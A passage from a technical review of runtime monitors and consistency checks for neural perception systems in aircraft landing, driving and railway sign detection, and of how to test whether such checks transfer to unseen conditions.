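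The check can also miss a fault that moves all the corners together. A slightly misaligned camera shifts the whole runway in the image, and the solver can account for much of that shift by computing a wrong position. For the same reason, the check would pass a network that picks out a parallel runway of the same size.

### Bounding the error that remains

Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, address faults that pass the test. For each direction of position or rotation, they calculate a bound on the error:

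bound = g · λ + k · σ

Here g is the most that a faulty corner can move the estimate per unit of contradiction it causes. The factor λ is the largest contradiction that the test could plausibly miss, σ is the ordinary uncertainty of the estimate, and k is a safety factor. If the bound exceeds the largest error that is safe for landing, the system reports that it is unavailable.

The bound holds only if enough corners are correct to fix the aircraft's position and orientation. With s faulty corners out of four, the condition is 2(4 − s) ≥ 6, which allows only one faulty corner. A misplaced runway end moves two corners, so the bound does not cover the 184-metre error, even though the earlier experiment detected it. If other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns would remain. The condition would then be 2(4 − s) ≥ 3, which allows two faulty corners.

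The calculation also requires the probability that a corner is faulty. Satellite operators have years of records, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues point out that nobody has comparable figures for neural networks. They assume that corners fail independently and that cases with too many faults to monitor are rare enough to ignore. Even if corners failed independently, each in 1% of images, two or more would fail together in about 6 of every 10,000 images. International standards for satellite landing guidance allow around 2 undetected dangerous errors in 10 million approaches.

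The test may also fail to catch errors close to the runway. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) notes that corners can be hidden or fall outside the image on final approach. Three corners provide only six numbers for six unknowns, so even wrong points may fit some position perfectly and pass the test. The paper proposes detecting the runway's lines as well, but does not measure how much this improves the position estimate.

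### An obstacle detector with stated limits

The runway check works only if a network reports a runway. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied a conventional lidar program that finds obstacles independently of the network, so it can also reveal objects the network has missed.

The program measures the angle of the line from each lidar point to the next one up in the same column. The angle is near 0 on a flat road and 90 degrees on an upright surface. The program marks an obstacle where the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the angle must go from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more and the program is certain to detect the obstacle.

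When only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how high the beam hits. If the last point on the road is one metre in front of a box and the next beam hits the box 20 centimetres up, the angle is 11 degrees and the program detects the box. At 15 centimetres, the angle is 8.5 degrees and the program classifies the box as road. Engineers can use such calculations to work out the smallest obstacle the program will always detect at each distance, and then how fast the car can safely drive.

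Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 randomly chosen driving scenes from the public Waymo Open Dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them and left 163 possible misses. Bansal and colleagues inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or misplaced, and the other 10 to the program splitting one vehicle into several pieces. They concluded that the program had missed none of the obstacles.

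This is better evidence than most checks have, but the people who proposed the method reviewed the possible misses themselves. The total also counts some objects more than once because they appear in successive frames. For example, all ten split detections were of a single vehicle.

All 16 scenes had clear weather. The guarantee assumes that every beam returns from the first solid surface it meets, and Bansal and colleagues state that dust, smoke, fog and rain can break this assumption. Jackson and colleagues' monitor also uses lidar geometry, but it treats missing data as a reason to stop. If rain absorbs the beams, the monitor detects a gap in the evidence and does not let the car continue, whereas the obstacle detector has no points from which to detect anything.

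A check can also compare two sensors. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, require a camera network and a lidar network to report consistent objects within a zone calculated from the car's speed and steering. Glare that blinds only the camera should cause a disagreement, but an object that both networks miss causes none. The researchers set the thresholds by experiment and evaluated the check qualitatively, on a model car in a laboratory.

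### Rules about successive frames

Checks on motion use the fact that solid objects do not vanish and reappear. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that turns these formulas into running monitors. In their notation, Y means "in the previous frame". A rule against one-frame disappearances could be

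¬(p ∧ Y¬p ∧ YYp)

where p means that the detector's confidence in a particular object is above 0.5. The formula forbids an object to be present now, absent one frame ago and present two frames ago. It refers only to the past, so a monitor can evaluate it at once.

The library also calculates a margin, which shows how far the signal is from breaking the rule. For a single comparison, the margin is the confidence minus 0.5. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smallest value. Here is an invented example:

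| Frame | Confidence | Margin | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | – | too early to test |
| 2 | 0.80 | – | too early to test |
| 3 | 0.30 | +0.30 | holds |
| 4 | 0.85 | −0.20 | broken |
| 5 | 0.70 | +0.35 | holds |

In frame 4, the three parts of the formula have margins of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.30. The smallest is 0.20, and the "not" reverses its sign, giving −0.20. The confidence in frame 3 would have had to be 0.2 higher to avoid the alarm.

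This rule raises an alarm only when the object reappears in the detector's reports, so it raises none if the object never does. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres between frames 3 and 4. Cheng and colleagues stress that this kind of delay can leave too little room to brake.

Earlier work developed the idea for cameras. Timed quality temporal logic, published in 2018, added object classes and confidence scores to the formulas, and a 2021 tool called PerceMon added relations between bounding boxes. Researchers at Stanford University, who called their rules model assertions, reported in 2020 that at least 88% of a sample of flagged outputs were real errors. That figure measures precision, so it doesn't account for errors the rules failed to flag.

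These rules don't use colour or brightness, but they depend on the camera's frame rate. At 30 frames per second, if an object disappears for one frame, the gap between sightings is about 0.07 seconds, and the detector is probably at fault. At five frames per second the gap is 0.4 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to pass behind a pole. The rules also need a tracking program to match objects from frame to frame, and they catch only unstable errors, so they would miss a detector that steadily reports a stop sign on a poster as a real one.

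### Positions and maps

A check can also use the vehicle's position instead of the image. Dario and colleagues tested a hand-written rule that accepts an image only if the aircraft is inside a standard landing corridor, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training.

The rule on its own rejected 20.5% of the images. The detector was wrong on 22% of the rejected images and 19.6% of the accepted ones, compared with 20.2% of all images, so the rule was hardly better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random.

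Dario and colleagues then added blur, noise, fog and changes of brightness to the images. The strongest noise raised the detector's error rate to 81.6%. They left the rule out of this part of the experiment because the position data hadn't changed, so the rule would have made the same decisions. A rule that ignores the image won't start rejecting good images because of fog, but it also can't detect when fog has made an image unusable.

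A map-based check, such as the railway safety shield, is more informative because it compares each report with what should be there. In a real yard, it would need a current map and an accurate position. A 3-degree error in the train's estimated heading would shift the apparent position of a sign 50 metres ahead by 2.6 metres. That may be enough to assign the sign to the wrong track, since tracks in German stations are often about 4.5 metres apart. A wider tolerance would avoid false rejections but would accept more signs from neighbouring tracks. The heading error is the same at noon and at night, but it can change with satellite reception or after someone replaces the camera.

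### Tests on unseen conditions

None of these studies set limits on both error rates in advance and then tested a physical check in light or weather that wasn't used to design it. Dario and colleagues came closest by testing on 79 new runways, but their images were synthetic and their position data contained no sensor error. The physical argument for transfer is strong for the lidar certificate, because poor measurements usually lead to a refusal. It is weaker for the runway check, because the check's tolerance depends on a network's estimate of its own errors.

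Suitable test data are also scarce. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*PASS*, 2026) point out that existing runway image collections lack controlled disturbances and labels for the conditions in each image. They built a simulator that produces continuous landing sequences with known positions, adjustable weather and deliberate sensor errors. With such data, engineers could measure how often a runway check fails as fog thickens or a camera drifts out of alignment. The engineers would still have to show that the simulated errors match those of a real camera, and Zhu and colleagues caution that realistic-looking images are not enough to show this.

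## Do rules over learned features, or fully learned monitors, transfer better?

The railway sign check specifies both what a sign looks like and how to find those features in the pixels. The second step fails at dusk or in fog, so some researchers keep the hand-written rules but train networks to detect the features. Others drop the rules and fit a monitor to data.

### KEMLP: hand-written rules, learned features

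*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a mixed design called KEMLP, which classifies pictures of traffic signs that another program has already cropped. A main network identifies the sign, and 18 auxiliary models detect specific borders, such as an octagon, or contents, such as an arrow or the digits "50". Hand-written rules link these features to 12 German sign classes.

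To find a border, a standard program separates the sign from its background and deletes everything except the border pixels, and one of the auxiliary networks then decides whether they form, for example, an octagon. For the contents, an edge filter first extracts the outlines. Each class has one rule of each of two types:

- A permissive rule infers the sign from the feature: if the border is an octagon, this is a stop sign.
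- A preventative rule infers the feature from the sign: if this is a stop sign, the border must be an octagon.

The railway check works like a preventative rule because it rejects a report when the feature is missing. Permissive rules need a feature that no other sign in the set shares. Six of the 12 signs have a unique border, and Gürel and colleagues used the signs' contents for the other six. They also trained separate border detectors for the two rule types. The detector for the permissive rule "if there is an octagon, it is a stop sign" rarely reports an octagon that isn't there, and the detector for the preventative rule "if it is a stop sign, there is an octagon" rarely misses a real one.

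KEMLP adds up the evidence instead of letting one broken rule decide. For a single sign, the score is

score = b + w₀(2s₀ − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

Here s₀ is 1 if the main network reports the sign and 0 if it doesn't. Each sᵢ is 1 if a permissive detector finds its feature, and each sⱼ is 1 if a preventative detector does. The w's are weights and b is a constant. A positive score means the sign is probably present. Suppose the main network reports a stop sign with a weight of 2, b is zero, and the preventative detector, with a weight of 3, finds no octagon. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, so KEMLP rejects the network's detection. If the network's weight were 4, the score would be +1 and KEMLP would accept the detection.

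Training sets the weights. The main network was almost perfect on ordinary images, so training gave it nearly all the weight and the rules had no effect. Gürel and colleagues solved this by randomly flipping the network's answer in a share of the training examples. A person has to choose that share, based on how often they expect the main network to be fooled.

### When the theory predicts a gain

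The theory assumes that, for a given sign and a given kind of image (ordinary or altered), the models make their mistakes independently. In the simplest case, the main network is right on every ordinary image and wrong on every altered one, there are n rules of each type, and all the detectors are equally good. Let α be the rate at which a detector gives the right evidence and ε the rate at which it gives the wrong evidence. KEMLP's accuracy is then at least

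1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²)

If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.2, five rules of each type guarantee 97%. One rule of each type, which is what every sign had in the experiment, guarantees only 51%.

A more general result gives a condition under which KEMLP must beat the main network. With equally good detectors, it is

(a − ½ + n(α − ε)) / (n + 1) > √(4 ln(1/(1 − A)) / (n + 1))

where a is the main network's accuracy on one kind of image and A is its average over both kinds. The condition must hold for ordinary and for altered images. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and the network gets all the ordinary images right but only 5% of the altered ones. Even perfect detectors would then need five rules of each type. KEMLP can do better than its guarantee, but the case for it has to come from the measurements.

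The independence assumption is also doubtful in bad weather. Fog makes both the border and the contents of a sign harder to see, and both kinds of detector rely on the same program to separate the sign from its background. If that program fails, both detectors are likely to fail.

### Results on altered images

The test set had 3,888 images. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary main network on its own and as part of KEMLP.

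| Images | Main network alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Changed contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Changed brightness | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Fog designed to fool the main network | 59.7% | 77.0% |
| The same, stronger | 34.2% | 62.8% |

The large gain for contrast is encouraging, because hand-set thresholds handle contrast poorly. But KEMLP gains only 1.9 percentage points in ordinary fog and loses 1.1 points on ordinary images. On these figures, it would make fewer mistakes than the main network alone only if more than about 37% of the images were foggy.

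KEMLP did much better against fog designed to mislead the main network. This test favoured KEMLP because the fog was not designed to mislead the other 18 models. When Gürel and colleagues designed the weaker version of the fog to mislead a copy of the whole system instead, the gain fell from 17 points to 8. In another test, they digitally added stickers to 40 pictures of stop signs. The main network recognised 2 and KEMLP recognised 35.

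Gürel and colleagues' description of the training mentions no images with fog or altered contrast or brightness, so these alterations were probably new to all the models. However, the researchers chose some of what they reported after seeing the results. Of 15 kinds of natural corruption, they reported the three that had lowered the main network's score by more than ten points. They also tried 11 values for the share of flipped answers and reported the best one for each table, though KEMLP still came out ahead when they fixed the share at one half.

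Gürel and colleagues compared KEMLP only with single networks. A group of 19 networks without any rules might have gained as much, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rules and how much from the extra models. They used only 12 of the 43 classes in the German collection because rules and detectors for all 43 would have taken too much work. Every test image showed one of those 12 signs, so KEMLP never had to reject a bush or a shop sign, and its false acceptance rate on such objects is unknown.

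### Monitors that compare an image with the training data

A fully learned monitor doesn't require a hand-written description of an object such as a stop sign. Many of these monitors measure how far a new image, or the network's response to it, is from the training data.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons near the network's output were on for each training image that the network classified correctly. Their monitor warns if the on-off pattern for a new input differs from every stored pattern by more than a set number of neurons. Their monitor for German stop signs watched a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer.

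When the monitor allowed no differing neurons, it warned on 32.9% of the images, and the network was wrong on 10.1% of those. When it allowed three, it warned on 4.6%, and the network was wrong on 54.5% of those. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 240 images. If so, loosening the limit reduced false warnings from 71 to 5, while the number of errors caught fell from 8 to 6. That is a good trade, but the result depends on a handful of errors, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

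*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that the monitor raised too many false alarms on a physical race track in a laboratory, partly because of tiny changes in lighting during the day. There was enough training data for the driving network to work, but not enough for the monitor to identify which variations were harmless.

To fix this, Cheng stored a range of neuron values for each training image, wide enough to cover every small change up to a chosen size. The new monitor provably never warns about an image within that distance of a training image. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, or from one every 16 seconds to one every 80 at ten images per second. Cheng also tested darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, none of which were in the training data. The original monitor detected these at a "substantially higher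 rate" than it raised false alarms, and the new one did about as well, but the paper gives no figures. The proof does not guarantee that the monitor will warn when the network is wrong.

### German monitors, Belgian signs

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, ran a test closer to the question of transfer. They fitted three monitors to German signs, then mixed in Belgian ones and measured how well each monitor told the two apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The monitor that measured the error in reconstructing each image scored 0.01, the one that compared neuron values with stored ranges scored 0.23, and the one that used an adjusted confidence score got 0.03.

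The scoring was harsh because it treated every Belgian sign as new. Belgian and German stop signs look almost the same, but a monitor lost points for accepting a Belgian one even if the network had read it correctly. The low scores show that the monitors could not tell which country a sign came from, but they don't measure how many misread signs the monitors accepted.

The reconstruction monitor worked well in snow but not in fog, scoring 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. The rates printed beside these scores make sense only if the columns for false alarms and misses are swapped. Read that way, the monitor flagged all the snowy images, 7% of the foggy ones and 29% of the unaltered ones. The difference between snow and fog might arise because snow adds sharp white specks that are hard to reconstruct, while fog leaves a smooth image that is easy to reconstruct.

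All three monitors also lowered the network's score on familiar signs. On the same scale, the network scored 0.96 at classifying German signs by itself, and between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its answers. The network was small even for 2021, with about 100,000 parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to what current monitors can do.

### Newer learned monitors

In their 2026 runway study, Dario and colleagues used two learned monitors alongside the hand-written rule on the aircraft's position. The first measures four properties of the whole image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is roughly how varied the pixel values are. It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. If each limit excludes 1% of ordinary images, the four together exclude up to 4%. The second monitor compares values from just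 before the detector's output with boxes drawn around the values from correct detections. It is similar to one of the methods in the 2021 benchmark.

The two monitors detect different things. An image unlike the training data may cause no error, and a detector can fail on an image that looks ordinary. The first monitor should detect fog, which removes edges and colour, but it cannot detect a false runway in a clear picture. Dario and colleagues fitted both monitors to 6,410 uncorrupted images of 22 runways and tested them on other runways, with and without added corruption. They were tested more thoroughly on new places and image conditions than the other learned monitors described here, although all the images were synthetic.

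A monitor can also learn rules that people can read. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a monitor on eight facts about each driving image, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. The method sorted the images into ten overlapping groups and learned one rule for each. The rules for two groups predicted that the detector would miss something. The typical image in one group was a dark image of a city street on a clear night, and in the other it was an overcast city street in the daytime. An engineer can dispute such a rule or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

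The rules were readable, but they caught very few errors. Salvi and colleagues removed images taken in the conditions they had excluded, which left 87% of the 2,626 test images. The detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the remaining images. The rules caught the error in 1.75% of the images and let it pass in 39.7%. A monitor that decided at random caught errors in 20.2% of the images, but it also wrongly rejected 23.6%, compared with 1.4% for the rules. The rules caught none of the misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car.

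The paper suggests that the monitor had little left to gain because the detector was already reliable in the remaining conditions. That is hard to accept with errors in two images out of five. These figures also don't fit the abstract's claim that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. The training and test images came from a single split of one data set, so the experiment didn't test new conditions. In a car, the monitor would also need a source for the weather and road type, which people had labelled by hand.

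### Correcting an output instead of rejecting it

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) replaces a doubtful estimate with a cautious one. In its simulations, a car follows another car and keeps to its lane. A learned model maps the perception system's estimate to a set of true situations that could have led to it. A hand-written formula then picks the riskiest situation, for example the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead, and the controller acts as if it were true.

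The car provably stays safe if the true situation is always in the set, the controller would be safe with perfect perception, and the formula ranks the risks correctly. On test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. At that rate, with ten estimates per second, the first condition would fail almost once a second on average.

Miao and colleagues ran 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Without the correction, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of these safe, and on average the car took only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true situation fell outside the set.

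The results vary widely by controller. By a count from the published table, the correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. All three used the same learned model, so a success rate measured with one controller may not hold for another. The three test roads were in the training data. That data covered 20 kinds of weather, and Miao and colleagues don't say whether these included the six test conditions.

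### Specifications in ordinary words

A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, might let engineers write a specification as a sentence, such as "a white disc with a level black stripe", instead of choosing a brightness threshold or training a separate detector for each feature. CLIP, one such model, did well on unfamiliar sign designs in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

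A model's accuracy at classifying signs doesn't measure how often it would accept another network's false detections, especially if both networks learned from similar photographs and make similar mistakes. A check written as a sentence would be easy to read, but nobody could prove that the model applies it correctly, and the model would become a large new part of the trusted base.

### Comparing the three approaches

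| | Hand-written visual check | Rules over learned features | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must specify | Features, tolerances and image processing | Features and their links to each class | What to measure and when to warn |
| Data needed | Images to set the tolerances | Labelled examples of every feature, and more to set the weights | The detector's training data or a record of its errors |
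| How a failure shows | A named condition fails, such as the angle | A named feature is missing, but the reason may be hidden in a network | Usually a high score or an unfamiliar pattern, with no cause given |
| What engineers can verify | That the code meets the specification | The rules and the arithmetic, but not the feature detectors | That warnings follow the stored limits |

The differences matter most when something changes, such as when a railway introduces a new stop sign. For a hand-written check, an engineer has to describe the new sign and choose new tolerances. KEMLP would need a new rule and probably a newly trained detector. A monitor based on training data needs only new images, but until it gets them it may reject every new sign or accept them all, and engineers can't tell which by reading the monitor.

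KEMLP has the best evidence of coping with altered light, mainly because of its result on contrast. Its feature detectors can adapt to variations that a fixed threshold can't, while the rules still define what a sign should look like. However, this adds 18 more learned models to the trusted base. The evidence for the learned monitors is weaker. They react to unfamiliar images, but whether they react to the dangerous ones seems to depend heavily on the kind of change, as with snow and fog.

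None of these studies compares a hand-written visual check with a learned monitor on the same detector in unseen conditions. Gürel and colleagues did not test their rules as a simple veto with hand-set thresholds, and Ferreira and colleagues compared only learned monitors. Dario and colleagues used both kinds in one system, but their hand-written rule ignores the image. The railway check's refusal rates can't be compared with the figures above because the images, detectors and definition of an error were all different.

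## What test would show how far a check transfers?

A convincing test of the railway sign check would use photographs of real signs from yards and seasons that its designers had not seen. It would also need an agreed pass mark, because nobody can judge a 10% false rejection rate until the railway has said what rate it can tolerate.

### Freezing the check

The team starts by writing down everything that affects a verdict. For the railway check, that includes the five published tolerances, as well as the brightness threshold, the crop size, the OpenCV version and what the train does after a refusal. The team then changes none of these until the results are in.

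The authors then list every image they looked at while choosing those values, with its place, date, camera and light. The list is needed because an engineer's experience, unlike a network's training set, isn't stored in files. For example, an engineer may have allowed 18 degrees of tilt because of one photograph of a leaning post.

Testers also set the pass marks before the test. A railway might require a false acceptance rate below 1% and a false rejection rate below 5% in every condition, with a stricter false rejection limit for stop signs if the train ignores rejected reports.

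### Keeping whole conditions out

Machine learning teams often test on a randomly chosen set of held-out images, which overstates transfer. Suppose a team photographs four yards equally often. The check rejects 2% of correct detections in three of them and 30% in the fourth, where the posts lean, for an overall rate of 9%. A random split puts images of every yard in both the tuning and test sets, so both show about 9% and the test seems to confirm the figure. If the team had tuned the check on the first three yards and tested it on the fourth, it would have expected 2% and found 30%.

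Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured this effect for networks that plan a car's path. In a standard benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene. They retrained the same models on a split that kept training and test places apart, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The models that used cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower with the new split, while a model without sensors lost only 1.5. For one model, the gap was 6.9 points at places the original training drives had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Networks that draw road maps from camera images can lose far more. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), the best one fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on a standard accuracy score once the training and test places no longer overlapped.

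The detector that feeds a check can memorise a street, even though a check with only five tolerances cannot. In a familiar yard, the detector may draw tighter boxes, and the check will then reject fewer of them. The yard that the team holds out for testing therefore has to be new to the detector as well as to the people who wrote the check.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends separating data by time as well as place. For railway signs, the team could hold out all the data from one yard, one winter and one camera model. It should report the results for each separately.

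Altered copies have the same weakness as a random split. A blurred copy of a photograph still shows the same post with the same lean and the same dirt, so it tests only the response to blur. Darkening a noon photograph leaves the noon shadows in place. If the original was used to set a tolerance, its copies don't belong in the test. Zhao and colleagues followed this rule in their collection of traffic signs, keeping each original and all its altered copies on the same side of the split.

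Researchers can retrain a network from scratch for each country they hold out, but engineers can't forget what they learned at a yard. If the check fails there, they will study the signs it refused and adjust the tolerances, and the yard then counts as design material. A railway that expects several rounds of testing therefore needs several yards in reserve.

### Choosing the combinations

A sign may be legible when it is dirty and legible at dusk, but not when it is both. A test plan therefore has to combine conditions. Here is an example with five factors:

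| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Wear | clean, faded, dirty |
| Light | noon, dusk, low sun, night |
| Weather | dry, rain, fog |
| Viewing angle | 0°, 15°, 30° to the side |
| Site | A, B, C, D |

There are 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 combinations, too many to photograph. Pairwise testing asks for less: every value of each factor must appear at least once with every value of every other factor. The plan has 115 such pairs, and each photo session includes ten of them. Four kinds of light at four sites already make 16 pairs, and a session has only one light and one site, so no plan can manage with fewer than 16 sessions. Sixteen are enough:

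| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | clean, dry, 0° | faded, fog, 0° | dirty, dry, 15° | clean, rain, 30° |
| Dusk | faded, rain, 15° | clean, dry, 30° | clean, fog, 0° | dirty, dry, 15° |
| Low sun | dirty, fog, 30° | faded, dry, 15° | clean, rain, 0° | faded, dry, 0° |
| Night | dirty, fog, 15° | dirty, rain, 0° | faded, dry, 30° | clean, fog, 15° |

Sixteen random combinations would miss about 28 of the 115 pairs on average. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues) describes a larger test planned at the engineering company Bosch. The street scene had ten factors and 9,216 combinations after the team removed impossible ones, such as a wet road without reflections. Twenty-one tests covered all the pairs, while 50 random tests missed about three.

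They also examined Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, for pairs of object types that appear together or apart. Its 2,307 training images contained 89.8% of the possible pairs. Thirteen well-chosen combinations would have covered them all, so a small planned collection can avoid gaps that a large one has.

The share of possible pairs that a test contains is its combinatorial coverage. It does not show whether those pairs are new to the check. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a measure for that:

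new share = (pairs in the test but not in the design images) / (pairs in the test)

Suppose the authors designed the railway check using images from sites A and B, none taken at night, that covered all the remaining pairs. Then 37 of the 115 pairs (32%) are new. With a random split of a large collection, the share of new pairs would be close to zero. In the plan above, six sessions repeat familiar sites and light, and the other ten involve a new site, night or both. The team should report the two groups separately. It should also compare sites under the same light, because night is harder than noon even for a check designed for night.

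### What pairwise testing can miss

The 16 sessions contain at most 160 of the plan's 387 three-way combinations. No session, for example, shows a dirty sign in the rain at dusk. Suppose a check requires white paint to measure more than 90, and that dusk lowers the measurement from 200 to 120. Dirt and rain each remove 15% of the light. At dusk, a dirty sign or a wet one measures 102, and a dirty sign in the rain at noon measures 145, so the check accepts the sign under every pair of conditions. With all three together, the paint measures 87 and the check rejects the sign. The check could pass all 16 sessions without revealing this failure.

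Covering every triple would take at least 48 sessions. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how often failures need three causes. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that in one web server, a single value caused about 40% of failures and a pair of values another 30%, while nearly 90% involved three values or fewer. NIST, the US standards institute, reports on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that failures in the software it has studied involved at most six values. These figures describe bugs in ordinary programs, but dirt, rain and dusk each remove some light, and these small losses can add up to a failure without any bug in the code.

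In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a network's results under larger combinations of disturbances from its results under smaller ones. If disturbances act independently, their success rates multiply, so a network that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate disturbances should be right on about 50% when all three occur together. Because disturbances often interact, they trained a model on the results for one and two disturbances, and it estimated average results for three and four to within seven percentage points. The errors were larger and more variable for German traffic signs, which they darkened, blurred, overexposed and corrupted with transmission faults. A check with a fixed threshold could be even harder to predict. In the dirty-sign example, the success rate is 100% under each condition alone and under every pair, but zero under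 all three together.

Coverage also depends on which factors are listed. A plan that doesn't list the camera as a factor can reach 100% coverage with only one camera. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes choosing a meaningful coverage measure as an open problem.

### Three sets of images

Photographs of signs can only show how often the check rejects correct detections. To measure false acceptances, the team also has to collect false detections in every condition.

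The team runs the detector on the photographs from each session. A person labels the true signs, and the team uses a fixed overlap rule to decide which detections are correct. The team should also count the signs the detector missed.

Real false detections are harder to collect because a good detector makes few. Running several detectors over many hours of video from the same sites yields more of them and a wider variety. It also shows whether the check's performance depends on the particular detector, as the Düsseldorf group's refusal rates suggest. The most dangerous error, a stop sign labelled "track free", may hardly occur, but the team can create it by giving the check a real photograph with the wrong label. Each photograph of one of the three signs can be given two wrong labels this way, although the images on which a detector really confuses two signs may be unusual.

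The third set consists of lookalikes found or built for the test, such as parallel planks, window frames, a poster of the sign, or a mirrored Sh1. Whoever collects them should know the specification and try to defeat it. The false acceptance rate on this set does not measure how often such objects stand beside a track, so it should never be averaged with the real false detections. The set shows which objects the check accepts, so that somebody can then count them along the line.

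### Reporting the worst condition

The report should give the false rejection and false acceptance rates for each condition, and print the worst of each beside its average. False rejection rates of 2% at noon, 4% in low sun, 6% at dusk and 28% at night average 10% if each condition has the same number of images, but a yard that works mostly at night would have a rate close to 28%. The worst condition for false acceptances may be different, such as a site with many fences.

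Listing every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes software that labels images automatically and then searches for the named combinations on which a network does worst. It was tested on driving images and on RailSem19, a collection of railway scenes. When each group has few images, the worst result may be mostly due to chance, so the number of images matters as much as the choice of groups.

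### Scoring the effect on safety

Error rates treat every mistake alike, whatever the train does next. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes three scores that can take the consequences into account:

- Safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety of a system with perfect perception minus that of the monitored system.
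- Availability cost is how much of its task the system completes without the monitor minus how much it completes with it.

The simplest calculation counts an accepted false report as a loss of safety and a refused correct report as a loss of availability. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, the check refused 57 of the 950 correct ones and 48 of the 50 false ones. It looks excellent by this calculation, with a safety gain of 48/1,000 = 0.048, a residual hazard of 2/1,000 = 0.002 and an availability cost of 57/1,000 = 0.057.

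Now suppose that 20 of the 57 refused correct reports were stop signs and the other 37 allowed the train to pass. Of the 50 false reports, 40 were stop signs that did not exist, and the check refused them all. The other ten were real stop signs labelled "track free", and the check refused eight. Without the check, ten reports are dangerous and 40 cause a needless stop. What the check changes depends on how the train treats a refusal:

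| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Train stops after a refusal | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Train ignores refused reports | −0.020 | 0.030 | −0.040 |

All three rows use the same 1,000 verdicts. If the train stops, only the two accepted "track free" reports remain dangerous, and needless stops rise from 40 to 77. If the train carries on as though it had seen nothing, it passes the eight mislabelled stop signs, along with the 20 that the check refused and the two that it accepted. Dangerous cases then rise from 10 to 30, and there are no needless stops.

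A monitor that refuses reports at random is a useful baseline, because two of the monitors that Salvi and colleagues fitted to data did only about as well.

### Closing the loop

In a closed-loop test, each verdict changes what the vehicle does, and the vehicle's movement changes the next image. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* includes such a test, with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or when a box appeared suddenly. Over 53 runs with various image disturbances, the scores changed completely:

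| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but cut the car's driving time by 80%. A run lasted up to 220 frames, and a single alarm ended it. Even a false alarm rate of 1% per frame would end 89% of 220-frame runs early if the alarms were independent.

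Refusals that repeat have the opposite effect. Suppose the check refuses 20% of correct stop sign reports and the train receives ten images on each approach. If refusals were independent, the check would refuse all ten about once in ten million approaches. If it instead refuses every report of one sign in five, the image-level rate is still 20%, but the train gets no accepted report on 20% of approaches.

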